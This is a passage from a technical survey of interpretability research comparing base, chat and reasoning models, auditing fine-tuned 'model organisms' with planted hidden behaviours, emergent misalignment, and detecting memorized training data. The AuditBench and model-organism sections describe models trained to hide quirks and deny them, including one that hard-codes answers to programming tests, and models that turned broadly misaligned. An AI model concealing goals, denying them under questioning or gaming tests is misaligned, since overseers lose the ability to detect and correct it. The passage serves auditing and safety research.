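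Boppana and colleagues also ran the MMLU test on four Qwen distillations of R1. Early in the chain of thought, the probe predicted the final answer best in the full R1. In the 7B, 14B and 32B distillations, the probe's accuracy improved mainly towards the end, and in the 1.5B model it began close to chance. In the first half of the reasoning, the smaller models' text also kept closer pace with the probe than R1's did. A researcher who studied only the distillations would underestimate how early R1 can settle on an answer without saying so. The experiment can't show whether size or training explains the difference, because R1 differs from its distillations in both.

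## Comparing base, chat and reasoning versions of one model

A model distilled from R1 has the same architecture and size as the base model it started from, but not as R1 itself. Any difference between the distilled model and its base therefore comes from the further training. Model diffing looks for that difference inside the two models.

### A few points on a missing path

Developers release only some of the checkpoints from a model's training. For Llama 3.1 8B, outsiders have the base model, Meta's instruct model and DeepSeek's distillation of R1. Meta and DeepSeek both started from the base model, so comparing the instruct model directly with the distilled one would mix the effects of two separate kinds of training. DeepSeek built its 70B distillation on Llama 3.3 70B, for which Meta released no base model.

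Researchers use the 8B pair so often partly because both models fit on one GPU and Llama Scope already provides dictionaries for the base model. They can also download R1 itself and its base model, but the two together take up about 1.3 TB.

The Qwen pairs range from 1.5 to 32 billion parameters, so researchers can check whether a finding depends on scale. Qwen2.5-32B is also the starting point for QwQ-32B and one of the Open-Reasoner-Zero models, which learned to reason by reinforcement learning. Researchers can therefore compare distillation with reinforcement learning from the same base.

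### Subtracting activations

The simplest method runs both models on the same text and subtracts their activations at the same layer and token:

δ(x) = h_later(x) − h_base(x)

Researchers can meaningfully subtract one version's activations from another's because the later model inherited the base model's weights and usually keeps most of the directions that represent concepts. Two models trained separately could represent the same concept in unrelated directions, so the difference between their activations would mean little.

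A researcher can average δ over many texts or train an SAE on the differences. After fine-tuning on a narrow subject, the differences can reveal that subject even on unrelated text. A researcher can also run both models' activations through a dictionary trained only on the base model and look for features that have become more active. Barez and colleagues describe this as a simple baseline. The dictionary may have no feature for something new, because it was trained only on the base model.

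Fine-tuning a dictionary on the later model could add such entries, but some of them may come from the new text rather than the new model. Bricken and colleagues separate the two effects by fine-tuning the base model's dictionary in stages, changing the text and the model separately before combining them. Features that appear only when both have changed are the most likely to result from the model's fine-tuning.

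Researchers should also compare what the two models write. Barez and colleagues report that a language model that summarized the differences between many pairs of answers matched an SAE-based method in many respects and found more abstract differences in behaviour.

### Crosscoders and their false discoveries

A crosscoder is one dictionary shared by two models. It reads both models' activations and computes a single strength f_j for each feature, but gives the feature a separate direction in each model:

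ĥ_base = Σ f_j d_j,base + b_base

ĥ_chat = Σ f_j d_j,chat + b_chat

If a feature helps to rebuild only the chat model's activations, its base direction should shrink to zero. Researchers therefore sort features by comparing the lengths of the two directions:

Δ_j = ½ · (1 + (‖d_j,chat‖ − ‖d_j,base‖) / max(‖d_j,chat‖, ‖d_j,base‖))

A value near 0 marks a feature as base-only, a value near 0.5 as shared, and a value near 1 as chat-only.

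Minder, Dumas and colleagues (2025) showed in *Overcoming Sparsity Artifacts in Crosscoders to Interpret Chat-Tuning* that the original crosscoder training loss can make a concept shared by the base and chat models look new in the chat model. This can happen in two ways, both caused by the loss's penalty on each feature, f_j · (‖d_j,base‖ + ‖d_j,chat‖).

In *complete shrinkage*, the penalty removes a direction that the base model uses. Suppose a feature has strength 1, the penalty has weight 1, and the concept has length 3 in the chat model and 0.4 in the base model. The length a that minimizes (3 − a)² + a is 2.5 for the chat model, but the length that minimizes (0.4 − a)² + a is zero for the base model. The feature then looks chat-only, although the base model has a weaker version of it.

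In *latent decoupling*, the crosscoder learns a chat-only feature and reconstructs the base model's version of the same concept from other features. One shared feature with two directions of length 1 incurs a penalty of 2, and so do two separate features with one such direction each, so the penalty does not favor the shared feature. Minder and colleagues found pairs of chat-only and base-only features with exactly the same direction.

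To detect both faults, they take a supposedly chat-only feature and find the multiple β of its chat direction that best fits the base model's activations:

β_base = argmin over β of Σ ‖β f_j d_j,chat − h_base‖²

They calculate β_chat the same way and divide β_base by it. A ratio near 0 means the feature is specific to the chat model, and a ratio near 1 means it is equally present in both.

In the middle layer of Gemma 2 2B, the original crosscoder labelled 3,176 features chat-only, and most of them failed this test. A crosscoder that replaces the penalty with a limit on the number of active features avoids most of the problem, because splitting a concept in two uses up two of the allowed features instead of one, and nothing pushes the directions towards zero. Most of its chat-only features passed the test. Minder and colleagues saw similar effects in Llama 3 chat models and in models trained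 by reinforcement learning.

To test whether the features affect predictions, the researchers added selected features to the base model's activations and let the chat model's later layers finish the computation. Near the start of an answer, the half of the features that the corrected crosscoder ranked as most chat-specific closed 50% of the gap to the chat model's predictions, compared with 6% for the other half. Many of the chat-only features have clear meanings, such as a user stating something false or asking about the model's own experiences. About 40% are active mainly on the special tokens that mark conversation turns.

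Even the corrected crosscoder can't distinguish a new feature from an old one whose direction rotated during fine-tuning. It also misses much of the difference between the models. Over whole answers, its reconstruction error contained at least as much of that difference as its features did. *Delta-Crosscoder* (2026) adapts the method to narrow fine-tuning, where it found features that affect behaviour in all ten test models. Earlier methods found such features in four to six.

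### Crosscoders for R1's distillations

In *Towards Understanding Distilled Reasoning Models*, Baek and Tegmark (2025) trained crosscoders on Qwen models of 1.5, 7 and 14 billion parameters and their R1 distillations. Each original model and its distillation shared most features, but the features most specific to the distilled models included some for self-correction and for checking a calculation. Steering with a single feature could make a distilled model check its answer to "What is 5-1?" several times.

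They concluded that the distilled models have reasoning directions of their own, but they used the loss that makes shared features look new. In another test, removing features lowered the distilled models' scores for words such as "Wait" and "Therefore" but barely changed the base models' scores. Part of this difference comes from the choice of features, because they removed only those with a longer direction in the distilled model, so each removal took less away from the base model.

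Troitskii, Pal and colleagues (2025), in *Internal states before wait modulate reasoning patterns*, used the same kind of crosscoder at layer 15 of Llama 3.1 8B and its distillation. They estimated how much each of 32,768 features raises or lowers the probability of "wait" just before the model writes it, then studied the 50 that raise it most and the 50 that lower it most. The second group appeared to contain more features that are new in the distilled model, though Troitskii and colleagues warn that labelling features as new is unreliable.

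Some of the suppressing features made the model restart from an earlier step or express uncertainty. On 100 mathematics problems, steering with each of four features made answers 21% to 45% longer. None of the four clearly raised accuracy above the 81% baseline, and one reduced it to 61%.

### Transcoder adapters

Crosscoders learn both models' features and then sort them. Hu, Ward and colleagues (2026), in *Transcoder Adapters for Reasoning-Model Diffing*, learn only the change. They keep the base model's MLP in each layer fixed and train a small transcoder T beside it, so that

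MLP_base(x) + T(x) ≈ MLP_reasoning(x)

Every feature of T is therefore part of the change, so there is no need to separate new features from shared ones. The text that activates a feature shows where the later model computes something different, but not whether the information the feature responds to is new.

Hu and colleagues compared Qwen2.5-Math-7B with its R1 distillation. They added an adapter with 8,192 features to each of the 28 layers, about 229,000 features in all. The attention layers and token vectors came from the distilled model, so the adapters had to account only for the MLPs. They trained the adapters on 380 million tokens of reasoning written by QwQ-32B.

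The loss rewards matching the distilled model's predictions and activations while using few features. Another term penalizes any change in the predictions when either model's activations are run through the other's remaining layers. Without this term, the activations still matched closely, but mixtures of the two models' layers predicted much worse.

#### How well the adapters imitate the distilled model

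| Model | Top prediction differs from the distilled model's |
|---|---|
| Base model | 39.2% |
| Distilled model with the base model's MLPs | 28.5% |
| The same with adapters, L0 of 0.1 per layer | 13.6% |
| The same with adapters, L0 of 10 per layer | 9.2% |
| The same with the MLPs fully retrained | 8.5% |

An L0 of 0.1 per layer amounts to about three active features per token in the whole model, so a very sparse correction has a large effect. Retraining the MLPs gives roughly the best result to expect from this training text, which differs from DeepSeek's.

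With adapters, the model wrote answers as long as the distilled model's, from about 4,000 tokens on MATH-500 to 13,000 on the AIME 2025 competition, and typically recovered 50–90% of the distilled model's gain in accuracy. Without adapters, it wrote short answers and showed little sign of reasoning, so the changes to attention are not enough by themselves.

#### What the features respond to

A language model classified 7,000 of the features from an adapter with an L0 of 1.4. About 48% looked like ordinary language features, 37% responded to technical content in mathematics, science or code, and 8.6% were directly related to reasoning. Hu and colleagues suggest that reasoning training may have mainly increased the model's knowledge of technical subjects.

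The counts support this only weakly. A feature active on algebra could supply a fact or help choose the next step, and the classification doesn't distinguish between these roles. The number of features is also a poor measure of their influence, as the results on hesitation show.

#### The features behind "wait"

The researchers traced one case in detail, in which the model was solving a problem about number bases. It correctly found the bases 21 and 49 and gave their sum as 70, but its most likely next word was "Wait". The largest contributions to this prediction came from features that promote such words, and those features received input from features active on the prompt's formatting tokens. The answer 70 contributed almost nothing, and no adapter feature seemed related to checking it or to doubt.

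This suggests that the model had learned to write "Wait" at such points whether or not it had found a problem. However, the graph shows only the adapters' features as separate steps, so it could miss a check done by the base model's MLPs or attention.

Hu and colleagues then searched the whole adapter and found 4,812 features that strongly promote "wait", "hmm", "but" or "alternatively", and 811 that are active mainly at a fixed position in the prompt's formatting. Together these make up 2.4% of the adapter's features.

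Removing both groups reduced "wait" from 5.5 to 0.5 occurrences per 1,000 tokens and cut the average answer from 7,800 tokens to 3,500. Accuracy did not change on MATH-500, the AMC 2023 competition or GPQA Diamond, but it fell from 26% to 20% on AIME 2025, a difference of about two of the 30 problems. Adding only these features to the model without adapters raised the frequency of "wait" from almost zero to 8.2 per 1,000 tokens. Each group alone had a much smaller effect, as did 50,000 random features.

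The same features also affect the distilled model itself, where suppressing them shortened answers with only a slight loss of accuracy. Much of this model's hesitation therefore seems unnecessary for solving these problems, except perhaps the hardest. The study covers one small distilled model, so the result may not hold for R1.

### A direction the base model already had

*Reasoning-Finetuning Repurposes Latent Representations in Base Models* looked for the origin of backtracking in the R1 distillation of Llama 3.1 8B. The researchers ran both the base model and the distillation on the distilled model's chains of thought, then computed a backtracking direction for each, much as Venhoff and colleagues had. They used layer 10 activations from about 13 to 8 tokens before each instance of backtracking.

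The base model's direction and the distilled model's direction were similar, with a cosine of 0.74. Adding either one to the distilled model made it write "wait" and "hmm" far more often, by about the same amount. Neither direction made the base model backtrack.

The direction doesn't directly raise the probability of words such as "wait", so it probably represents something more abstract. A base model learns to predict text by people who change their minds, so it may need to represent signs that a writer is about to do so. If so, distillation taught the model to act on a signal it already computed.

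The direction is only part of the mechanism, since it is present in much of the distilled model's text and the model sometimes backtracks without it. Random noise also made the model write "wait" more often, though less than the direction did. The researchers present their result as proof that such a representation exists in one base model, not as a full explanation of backtracking.

### Steering a base model to reason

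In *Base Models Know How to Reason, Thinking Models Learn When*, Venhoff, Arcuschin and colleagues (2025) tested the broader claim that if a base model already has reasoning skills and lacks only the timing for using them, a reasoning model should be able to supply that timing.

1. They trained very small SAEs, with 5 to 50 features, on the average activations of 430,122 sentences from reasoning models. Each feature became a category, such as checking a result, and 10 to 20 categories described the sentences reasonably well.
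2. For each category, they trained a steering vector that makes the base model more likely to write the reasoning model's next sentence. They also trained one general vector for the overall style of a chain of thought.
3. The base model then wrote an answer while the reasoning model read along. At each token, the reasoning model's activations determined the category, and the software added the matching vector to the base model.
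4. The software tried several steering strengths and kept the token that the reasoning model found most likely.

The table gives the percentage of MATH-500 problems solved. The last column is the improvement from steering divided by the reasoning model's advantage over the base model.

| Base model | Reasoning model | Base | Steered base | Reasoning | Gap recovered |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B | R1 distillation | 66.2 | 68.4 | 78.6 | 18% |
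| Llama 3.1 8B | R1 distillation | 27.8 | 29.6 | 79.8 | 3.5% |
| Qwen2.5-14B | R1 distillation | 59.1 | 74.6 | 85.7 | 58% |
| Qwen2.5-32B | R1 distillation | 59.4 | 74.6 | 86.0 | 57% |
| Qwen2.5-32B | QwQ-32B | 63.4 | 84.4 | 86.4 | 91% |

The abstract reports a 91% recovery with only 12% of tokens steered. The 2026 version of the paper adds the Open-Reasoner-Zero models and reports a recovery of about 76% for models trained by reinforcement learning and 11% for distilled ones.

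Venhoff and colleagues also tested the parts of the method on the QwQ pair. With only the general vector, the base model solved 76.8% of the problems, closing 58% of the gap. Choosing categories at random gave 77.8%, and replacing the category vectors with random ones gave 77.2%. Using the right vectors at the right time therefore accounts for about a third of the gap, and much of the remaining improvement comes from a general shift towards the style of a reasoning model.

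The reasoning model supplied the timing and also helped to choose the words. Venhoff and colleagues rightly argue that about 15 vectors can't contain the answers to hundreds of different problems. But a reasoning model that repeatedly picks the better of several tokens can pass on more information than the vectors hold.

### Does reasoning training mostly redirect existing abilities?

Both studies conclude that the base model already has much of what reasoning training uses. Venhoff and colleagues say the base model can carry out each step and lacks only the timing. In the backtracking study, however, the base Llama did not backtrack even when steered, so the link from the signal to the behaviour was missing too. The methods may explain part of this difference, because Venhoff and colleagues trained their vectors to produce the behaviour, while the backtracking direction was a simple average.

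Work on reinforcement learning supports the idea of redirection. *What Does an LLM Learn from Reinforcement Learning?* (2026) examined 29 school-level problems that Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B solved only after such training. The base model solved all 29 when given 64 attempts at each. Some of these successes may be lucky guesses, but the base model's success rate on a single attempt was 23.5%. *Base Models Can Reason By Taking a Cue From Training Data* (2026) found that fixing the first two tokens of a base model's answer can bring it close to the version trained by reinforcement learning.

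The evidence against redirection is strongest for distillation. Steering Llama 3.1 8B recovered almost none of the gap on MATH-500, although it recovered 56% on the easier GSM8K. The earlier comparison of models given many attempts also found that distillation, unlike reinforcement learning, let a model solve problems its base model could not. The many subject-matter features in Hu and colleagues' adapters are also consistent with added knowledge.

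Some evidence also suggests that longer reinforcement learning adds something. *What Does an LLM Learn from Reinforcement Learning?* attributes most of the effect of short training to formatting but finds a modest gain in reasoning after longer training. Adding the relevant arithmetic features to the base model reproduced only a small part of the improvement. *Reasoning Fine-Tuning Induces Persistent Latent Policy States* (2026) reports that, in models of 1.5 to 32 billion parameters, reasoning training reorganizes how activations change over a whole chain of thought. It also reports that transplanting these dynamics into base models improved them, which would fit either view.

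*Reward Modeling for Reinforcement Learning-Based LLM Reasoning* (2026), a survey, calls the question unresolved. Redirection seems a good description of short reinforcement learning on a strong Qwen base model, but a poor one of the R1 distillation of Llama 3.1 8B, which researchers have often studied alongside the original model.

### What two endpoints cannot show

Comparing two versions of a model doesn't show the order in which the changes happened. A feature found only in the later version could have appeared at any point between the two, and other features may have appeared and then disappeared. Barez and colleagues describe attention heads that change function during training, and algorithms that persist while the components implementing them change. Even if both versions have the same ability, they may implement it differently.

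Comparing the released versions of a model does not show which part of training caused the differences between them. Meta's instruct model went through several stages of training, which together produced its differences from the base model. DeepSeek's distilled models went through only one stage, supervised fine-tuning, but DeepSeek has not released the training examples. Researchers who have intermediate checkpoints can restart training from one of them, change a single factor and compare the results. Outsiders can do this with Llama only from the released versions.

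The base model is also an uncertain baseline, because "base" refers to a stage of training and doesn't specify the training data. Developers can include conversations, worked solutions and chains of thought in pretraining. In Venhoff and colleagues' tests, the base model Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B solved 83.8% of GSM8K, while the version distilled from R1 solved 80.8%. There is evidence that Qwen's pretraining data included some benchmark problems.

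*Base Models Can Reason By Taking a Cue From Training Data* showed that even an arbitrary token can trigger reasoning if it replaces an existing cue in the training text. If a base model learned to reason from examples of reasoning, its ability doesn't show that ordinary text would have been enough. Llama 3.1 and Qwen2.5 came out before R1, so their base versions can't have learned from its output. Outsiders can't rule out that newer base models were pretrained on text from reasoning models.

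## Fine-tuning a released model on known data to test methods

Meta has not released Llama 3.3 70B's training data, so outsiders can't check an explanation of where one of the model's behaviours came from. Researchers get around this by training a downloaded model further themselves. They teach it something specific, such as a secret loyalty, and test whether a method can find it. They call such a model a model organism, after the mice and fruit flies that biologists study.

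### Building and auditing a model organism

1. Choose a model. It must be small enough to train and capable enough to show the behaviour.
2. Write the training data. Transcripts can show an assistant behaving in the chosen way, or documents such as news articles can describe the behaviour.
3. Train either all the weights or a small adapter.
4. Confirm that the behaviour appears when it should and rarely otherwise. If the model admits the behaviour when asked, the test is too easy.
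5. Hand the model to an auditor who doesn't know the answer. Repeat the audit without the tool under test, to see how much the tool contributes.

Most groups use a low-rank adapter (LoRA), which leaves each weight matrix W fixed and adds the product of two thin matrices:

W′ = W + BA

The rank r is the number of columns in B and rows in A. If W is 8,192 by 8,192, an adapter of rank 64 has about one million parameters, compared with 67 million in W.

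### AuditBench

*AuditBench* applies this procedure to 14 behaviours in Llama 3.3 70B Instruct. Some, such as flattering the user, appear in many answers. Others appear only in particular contexts, such as favouring Russia's interests in policy discussions or giving only positive feedback to people who work at Anthropic.

For each behaviour, the team trained some models on 6,000 chat transcripts (half of them ordinary conversations) and others on 40,000 documents describing the behaviour. Many of these models confessed when asked, so the team trained them to stop. One method was supervised fine-tuning (SFT) on answers rewritten to remove the confession. The other, KTO, also used the original confessions as examples of what to avoid. With 14 behaviours, two ways of teaching them and two ways of preventing confession, there are 56 models. The team also released Qwen3 14B versions, but compared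 the tools only on Llama.

The auditor was an AI agent, Claude Haiku 4.5, which could chat with the model and use one additional tool. It made ten guesses at the end of each run, and the run counted as a success if any guess was right.

With chat alone, the agent succeeded in 35.5% of runs. The best tool raised this to 58.0% by having a second language model write varied openings, which the target continued as plain text outside the chat format. A similar tool that made the target write the user's next message reached 53.2%, and one that forced the first words of its answer reached 51.6%. These tools don't need access to internals such as activations, but they need control over the exact text the model receives, which open weights always allow and many chat services don't.

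Five tools read or changed activations: Goodfire's dictionary, the logit lens, activation oracles and two kinds of steering. Their average effect depended on how the team had trained the target model.

| Behaviour taught with | Trained not to confess with | Change in success from adding an internal tool |
|---|---|---|
| documents | SFT | +6.7 points |
| documents | KTO | −3.5 points |
| transcripts | SFT | almost none |
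| transcripts | KTO | −3.8 points |

The five tools' average effect on success is close to zero, partly because steering towards honesty cut success to 22.3%. Models steered this way often reported faults they didn't have, and the agent followed these false leads. The other four tools improved success by about three percentage points on average.

Internal tools sometimes made the agent much more successful. On one document-trained model that was selectively skeptical of AI regulation, the agent succeeded in one of 16 runs with chat alone, eight with the dictionary and 14 with an activation oracle. But on a model that cheats by hard-coding the answers to programming tests, the dictionary showed features for the input and output formats of programming problems, and the agent responded with general questions about puzzles and code and missed the cheating. A stronger auditor might have used the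 same evidence better, so these results measure the tool and the agent together.

### Emergent misalignment in Qwen2.5

Researchers who write the training data may not know everything the model learned from it. Betley and colleagues fine-tuned models on 6,000 coding answers containing security holes that the answers did not disclose. The models then praised dictators and recommended crimes in reply to questions unrelated to code, as Nadaf (2026) recounts in *Emergent Misalignment Recruits a Pre-existing Persona Subspace*. Researchers call this spread from a narrow bad task to general behaviour emergent misalignment. It largely disappeared when the training prompts presented the same code as material for a security course.

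How often a model gives misaligned answers depends on the questions. GPT-4o did so 20% of the time on eight selected questions and 6% on 48 questions chosen in advance. Betley and colleagues reported 4.7% for Qwen2.5-Coder-32B-Instruct. Drake and Eberstadt (2026) repeated that procedure in *Transplanting, inverting, and preventing a misalignment persona* and found 6.6% among coherent answers. Training on harmful medical advice had a much larger effect. After Drake and Eberstadt trained all the weights of Qwen2.5-32B on it, about 22% of the model's answers to unrelated questions were misaligned.

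#### One direction or several

Soligo and colleagues found that a single direction in a model's activations accounted for much of the misaligned behaviour. By Nadaf's account, they computed the direction as a difference of average activations at layer 24. Removing it at every layer reduced one model's misaligned answers from 17% to 0.25%, while removing it at layer 24 alone reduced them to 4%. Removing the same direction from two models trained on other data eliminated 90% and 78% of their misalignment.

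Drake and Eberstadt got a weaker result with the model trained on medical advice. Removing its own direction from the most effective group of layers cut misaligned answers from 21.4% to 9.8%, while removing a random direction changed little. Removing the direction from a model trained on insecure code didn't help.

They also compared the directions from four kinds of training data, after rescaling the space so that directions in which all activations vary widely would not dominate. The code and medical directions had a cosine of 0.27, and the other pairs had cosines between 0.03 and 0.12. By comparison, retraining on the same code with new seeds gave directions with cosines of 0.75 to 0.84. Rescaling reduced the cosine between the directions for risky financial advice and extreme sports from 0.57 to 0.04. Soligo and colleagues' direction worked across several models, but these were all low-rank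 adapters on the same starting model, so the direction may be less general than their figures suggest.

#### Amplifying a character or eroding safety training

Nadaf looked for the relevant directions in Qwen2.5-14B-Instruct before fine-tuning it on bad advice. He ran the model on identical answers under two system prompts, one describing a reckless speaker and one a careful speaker, and kept the main directions in which the activations differed. Removing these directions throughout fine-tuning cut misaligned answers from 27.7% to zero, while removing the same number of random directions left the rate at 27.5%. Adding the directions he had kept to the model before fine-tuning produced misaligned answers up to 45.4% of the time.

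This is good evidence that the fine-tuning draws on something already in the model. But the model trained without those directions also failed to learn to give the bad advice, so the intervention may have removed its ability to play any reckless character. Removing the directions only after training eliminated just 36% of the misalignment.

*Re-Emergent Misalignment* (2025) offers a rival explanation, that training on insecure code erodes the model's earlier safety training. Drake and Eberstadt found that fine-tuning moved the instruct model's activations back towards the base model's. But secure code moved them about as far as insecure code without making the model misaligned, so this erosion can't be the whole explanation.

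#### How much the recipe matters

Drake and Eberstadt trained Qwen2.5-32B-Instruct on insecure code and got 3.4% misaligned answers with LoRA, compared with 0.3% when they trained all the weights. They suggest that an adapter has too little capacity to learn the coding task separately, so it uses a general bad character as a shortcut. They also tried to remove this character from a 7B model by steering it away from the corresponding direction during training on medical advice, but misaligned answers rose from about 24% to 50%, apparently because the training overcompensated for the steering.

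Other models often don't show the effect. Schreiber and Goldstein (2026), in *Overtrained, Not Misaligned*, trained 12 open-weight models on insecure code and found the effect with both seeds in only two, Qwen3-235B and DeepSeek-V3.1. In five of the seven runs that became misaligned, stopping training earlier avoided the misalignment and kept at least 90% of what the model had learned about the task. *Not All Misalignment Is Alike* (2026) compared eight newer and older models and found that Gemma 4-31B and Qwen3.8-27B were the least susceptible.

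Small details of the data also matter. In *An Emergent Mirage* (2026), a few good examples seemed to cure a misaligned model and protect it from further bad training. The protection disappeared once the researchers matched the lengths of the good and bad answers.

### Traces of the training topic

If narrow training leaves an unusually strong mark on a model's activations, a method can succeed by detecting that mark. *Narrow Finetuning Leaves Clearly Readable Traces in Activation Differences* (Minder, Dumas, Slocum and colleagues, 2025) tested this on 33 model organisms with 1 to 32 billion parameters, including Llama and Qwen models.

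Researchers ran each fine-tuned model and its original version on 10,000 pieces of unrelated web text, and averaged the difference in middle-layer activations at each of the first five tokens. They turned these averages into words by inserting them into a prompt that makes the model repeat a token. They also used the averages to steer the fine-tuned model. For a model trained on false facts about baking, the words included "Culinary". When they steered this model and asked it for a joke about a barista and a quantum physicist, the text turned to cake baking.

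An AI auditor that had this information and could ask each model five questions identified the general subject of training for 91% of the organisms. Without the information, it identified the subject for 39%, even with 50 questions. The traces were still readable when the researchers compared the fine-tuned model with the base model instead of the chat version, even though that difference also included all of the developer's post-training. Ordinary chat training left few or no traces.

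The likely cause is overfitting. Every training example concerns the same subject, so the model can lower its loss by representing that subject all the time. Removing the direction made the models worse at predicting the fine-tuning text, while two of the three tested became better at predicting ordinary web text.

Adding one pretraining document for every ten fine-tuning documents weakened the traces considerably, and when the two were mixed in equal amounts, the auditor generally failed. In Llama 3.2 1B, however, the added text also made the model learn the false facts less well, which may partly explain why the traces were harder to detect.

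This helps to explain why access to internals helped an auditor a lot here but little in *AuditBench*. Minder and colleagues' auditor could compare the model with its original version, which auditors in *AuditBench* could not do. The transcript-trained models in *AuditBench* were also trained on as many ordinary conversations as demonstrations.

### The Model Organism Lottery

In *The Model Organism Lottery*, Szablewski, Konar-Steenberg and colleagues (2026) built 61 organisms from OLMo 2 1B and Gemma 3 1B with three harmless quirks: believing false facts about cakes, preferring Italian food, and bringing up submarines in military discussions. To control for the strength of the behaviour, they adjusted the training so that different training methods produced each quirk at similar rates.

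Six of the seven training methods trained a finished model further on transcripts, documents or preference pairs, each with or without an equal amount of unrelated data. The seventh put the quirk into Ai2's own preference data and repeated the original preference training. This method is closer to how a behaviour might arise by accident, but it requires a model whose developer has released its preference data.

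The training method strongly affected how easily activation oracles, steering, the logit lens and the Jacobian lens could reveal a quirk. Quirks added through the original preference training were usually among the hardest to find with oracles and steering. Otherwise, the ranking of training methods changed from quirk to quirk, and sometimes between OLMo and Gemma. Changing the order of the training data made little difference, at least for the cake facts, so the variation is probably not due to chance in training.

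Mixing in unrelated data did not reliably hide a quirk. In eight comparisons using activation oracles, it substantially lowered accuracy twice, raised it twice and barely changed it four times. With the logit lens, mixing had a moderate tendency to hide the quirk, which is closer to what Minder and colleagues found, but many of the results were too weak to interpret.

Distillation hid quirks better than direct training did. Szablewski and colleagues had each model organism write transcripts, then trained a clean model of the other family on them, producing 96 more models. Oracles identified the quirk 16.3% of the time in these students, compared with 41.1% in directly trained models. A student learns only from the teacher's ordinary-looking answers, which may lack the unnatural style of the teacher's own training data.

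### When success on a planted behaviour carries over

If a method misses a behaviour that narrow training has left strong traces of in the activations, it will probably miss a fainter one. Success is harder to interpret, because it is evidence about behaviour from ordinary training only if the method also works on model organisms made with other recipes, especially distilled models and models whose quirk was introduced through the original post-training data. Nobody knows which recipe best resembles the way a real fault develops, so a good average result on easy model organisms could be misleading.

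The tool also has to beat an auditor who can use the best prompting methods. Several of *AuditBench*'s internal tools would have looked useful on document-trained models if they had been compared only with chat, but better prompts found more than those tools did. The organisms being compared should show the behaviour equally often, or a difference in how often they show it may be mistaken for a difference in how well the tool works.

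The auditor must have only what a real audit would provide. A researcher who plants a behaviour has an exact copy of the model from just before fine-tuning, but outsiders have no such copy for Meta's own instruct models. Szablewski and colleagues got most of their best results by comparing the fine-tuned model with the earlier copy, and often found little without that comparison.

*AuditBench* counts a run as successful if one guess in ten is right, so it doesn't penalize false alarms. These matter because an auditor of a real model has no known answer to check guesses against. Including untouched models in the test, without telling the auditor, would show how often a method reports a hidden behaviour that nobody planted.

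The quirks in *The Model Organism Lottery* are harmless and its models have about one billion parameters, so researchers still need to repeat the result with deception or sabotage in larger models. Emergent misalignment is a somewhat more realistic target because the broad behaviour was not in the training examples, but it still comes from narrow training. Olmo 3's preference data may offer a better test. Bhalla and colleagues traced invented links and increased compliance with harmful requests to examples that Ai2 had included for ordinary reasons. Researchers could give a model trained on that data to an auditor who has not seen the data, and they would already know much of what the auditor should find.

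## Inferring what a model was trained on from its weights

Researchers who fine-tune a released model know what data they added, but to learn what the developer used, they have to look for traces of it in the weights. The evidence is strongest when a model does something that would be nearly impossible if it had not been trained on the text, such as reproducing a long passage word for word. Other methods only suggest what kind of data the developer used, or find public text with a similar effect.

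### Memorized books

Cooper, Lemley and colleagues (2025), in *Extracting memorized pieces of (copyrighted) books from open-weight language models*, measured how much of 200 books each of 14 models had memorized. They gave a model 50 tokens from a book and calculated the probability that it would continue with exactly the next 50:

p = p₁ · p₂ · … · p₅₀

Each factor is the probability of the correct next token, given all the text before it. Running the model once over the passage gives all 50 factors, so the researchers don't have to generate text and wait for a match.

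The probability p that a model reproduces a 50-token passage is the product of the probabilities it gives each correct token, so p shrinks quickly. If the model gives every correct token a probability of 0.9, it reproduces the passage 0.5% of the time (0.9⁵⁰ ≈ 0.005). At 0.5 per token, p is about 10⁻¹⁵. Cooper and colleagues counted a passage as memorized if p was at least 0.1%, which requires a typical token probability of about 0.87. They also considered only the 40 most probable tokens at each step, so a passage with one token outside that list scores zero even if the model gives all the others a high probability.

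They repeated the test from a new starting point every ten characters and calculated the share of each book that lay within a memorized passage. For the first Harry Potter book, the share was 96.3% in Llama 3.1 70B. For *The Alchemist*, it was 49.1% in the same model but only 5.8% in Qwen2.5 72B and 3.9% in an early 67-billion-parameter DeepSeek model. Llama 3.1 8B memorized much less than the 70B version.

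Llama 3.1 70B could also write out almost all of the Harry Potter book, starting from the words "Mr. and Mrs. D". The software searched for the most probable continuation and supplied the next chapter heading whenever the model would have stopped. The result had a similarity of 0.992 to the original, where 1 is a perfect match.

Llama 3.1 70B had memorized far less of most books. It had memorized only about 0.6% of passages sampled at random from Books3, a collection of nearly 200,000 books that Meta used to train its Llama models.

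To check for false positives, the researchers tested Llama models on four books published in 2025, after Meta had trained the models. In one of the books, no passage except the copyright notice and popular quotations had a probability above 10⁻¹³%, a trillionth of the threshold. A match is therefore very strong evidence that the text was in the training data.

Finding that a model has memorized a passage doesn't show which document the passage came from. Microsoft did not train Phi 4 on whole copyrighted books, yet the model had memorized four short passages of a book by Ta-Nehisi Coates. These were famous quotations, including verses from the King James Bible and a line from a speech by Barack Obama, that were probably elsewhere in its training data.

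### Mathematics tests in Qwen's training data

Wu, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Reasoning or Memorization?*, applied a similar idea to benchmarks. They gave models the first 60% of each problem and counted how often the most probable continuation matched the rest exactly.

| Test | Qwen2.5-Math-7B | Qwen2.5-7B | Llama 3.1 8B |
|---|---|---|---|
| MATH-500 | 54.6% | 21.2% | 3.8% |
| AMC | 42.2% | 33.7% | 0% |
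| AIME 2024 | 20.0% | 13.3% | 0% |
| Minerva Math | 0.4% | 0.4% | 0% |
| AIME 2025 | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| LiveMathBench, May 2025 version | 0% | 0% | 0% |

Qwen2.5-Math-7B also gave the right final answer to 53.6% of the truncated MATH-500 problems, compared with 2.4% for Llama. On LiveMathBench, which is newer than both models, the figures were 2.0% for Qwen and 1.0% for Llama.

Models can sometimes guess the end of a problem when only a short part is missing. Given the first 80% of each problem, Llama completed 10% of the AIME 2025 questions and Qwen2.5-Math-7B completed 17%, although those questions were written after the models were trained. Guessing can't explain the results when the models were given only 60%, because both Qwen models then completed many problems from older tests and none from the two newest.

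Minerva Math is also older than Qwen2.5, but the Qwen models completed almost none of it, so researchers have to check each test separately for contamination. Wu and colleagues found similar memorization in Qwen3.

### Why random rewards improved Qwen

Contamination may explain a surprising result about reinforcement learning. In *Spurious Rewards*, Shao, Li and colleagues (2025) trained models on mathematics problems with several kinds of reward, some unrelated to whether the answer was right. Before this training, Qwen2.5-Math-7B solved 49.4% of MATH-500.

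| Reward given for | Gain on MATH-500, percentage points |
|---|---|
| the correct answer | 29.1 |
| the model's own most common answer | 27.1 |
| a particular wrong answer | 24.1 |
| a coin flip | 21.4 |
| putting the answer in a box | 13.8 |

Llama 3.1 8B Instruct and Olmo 2 7B gained little from the coin flip or the wrong answers, or got worse.

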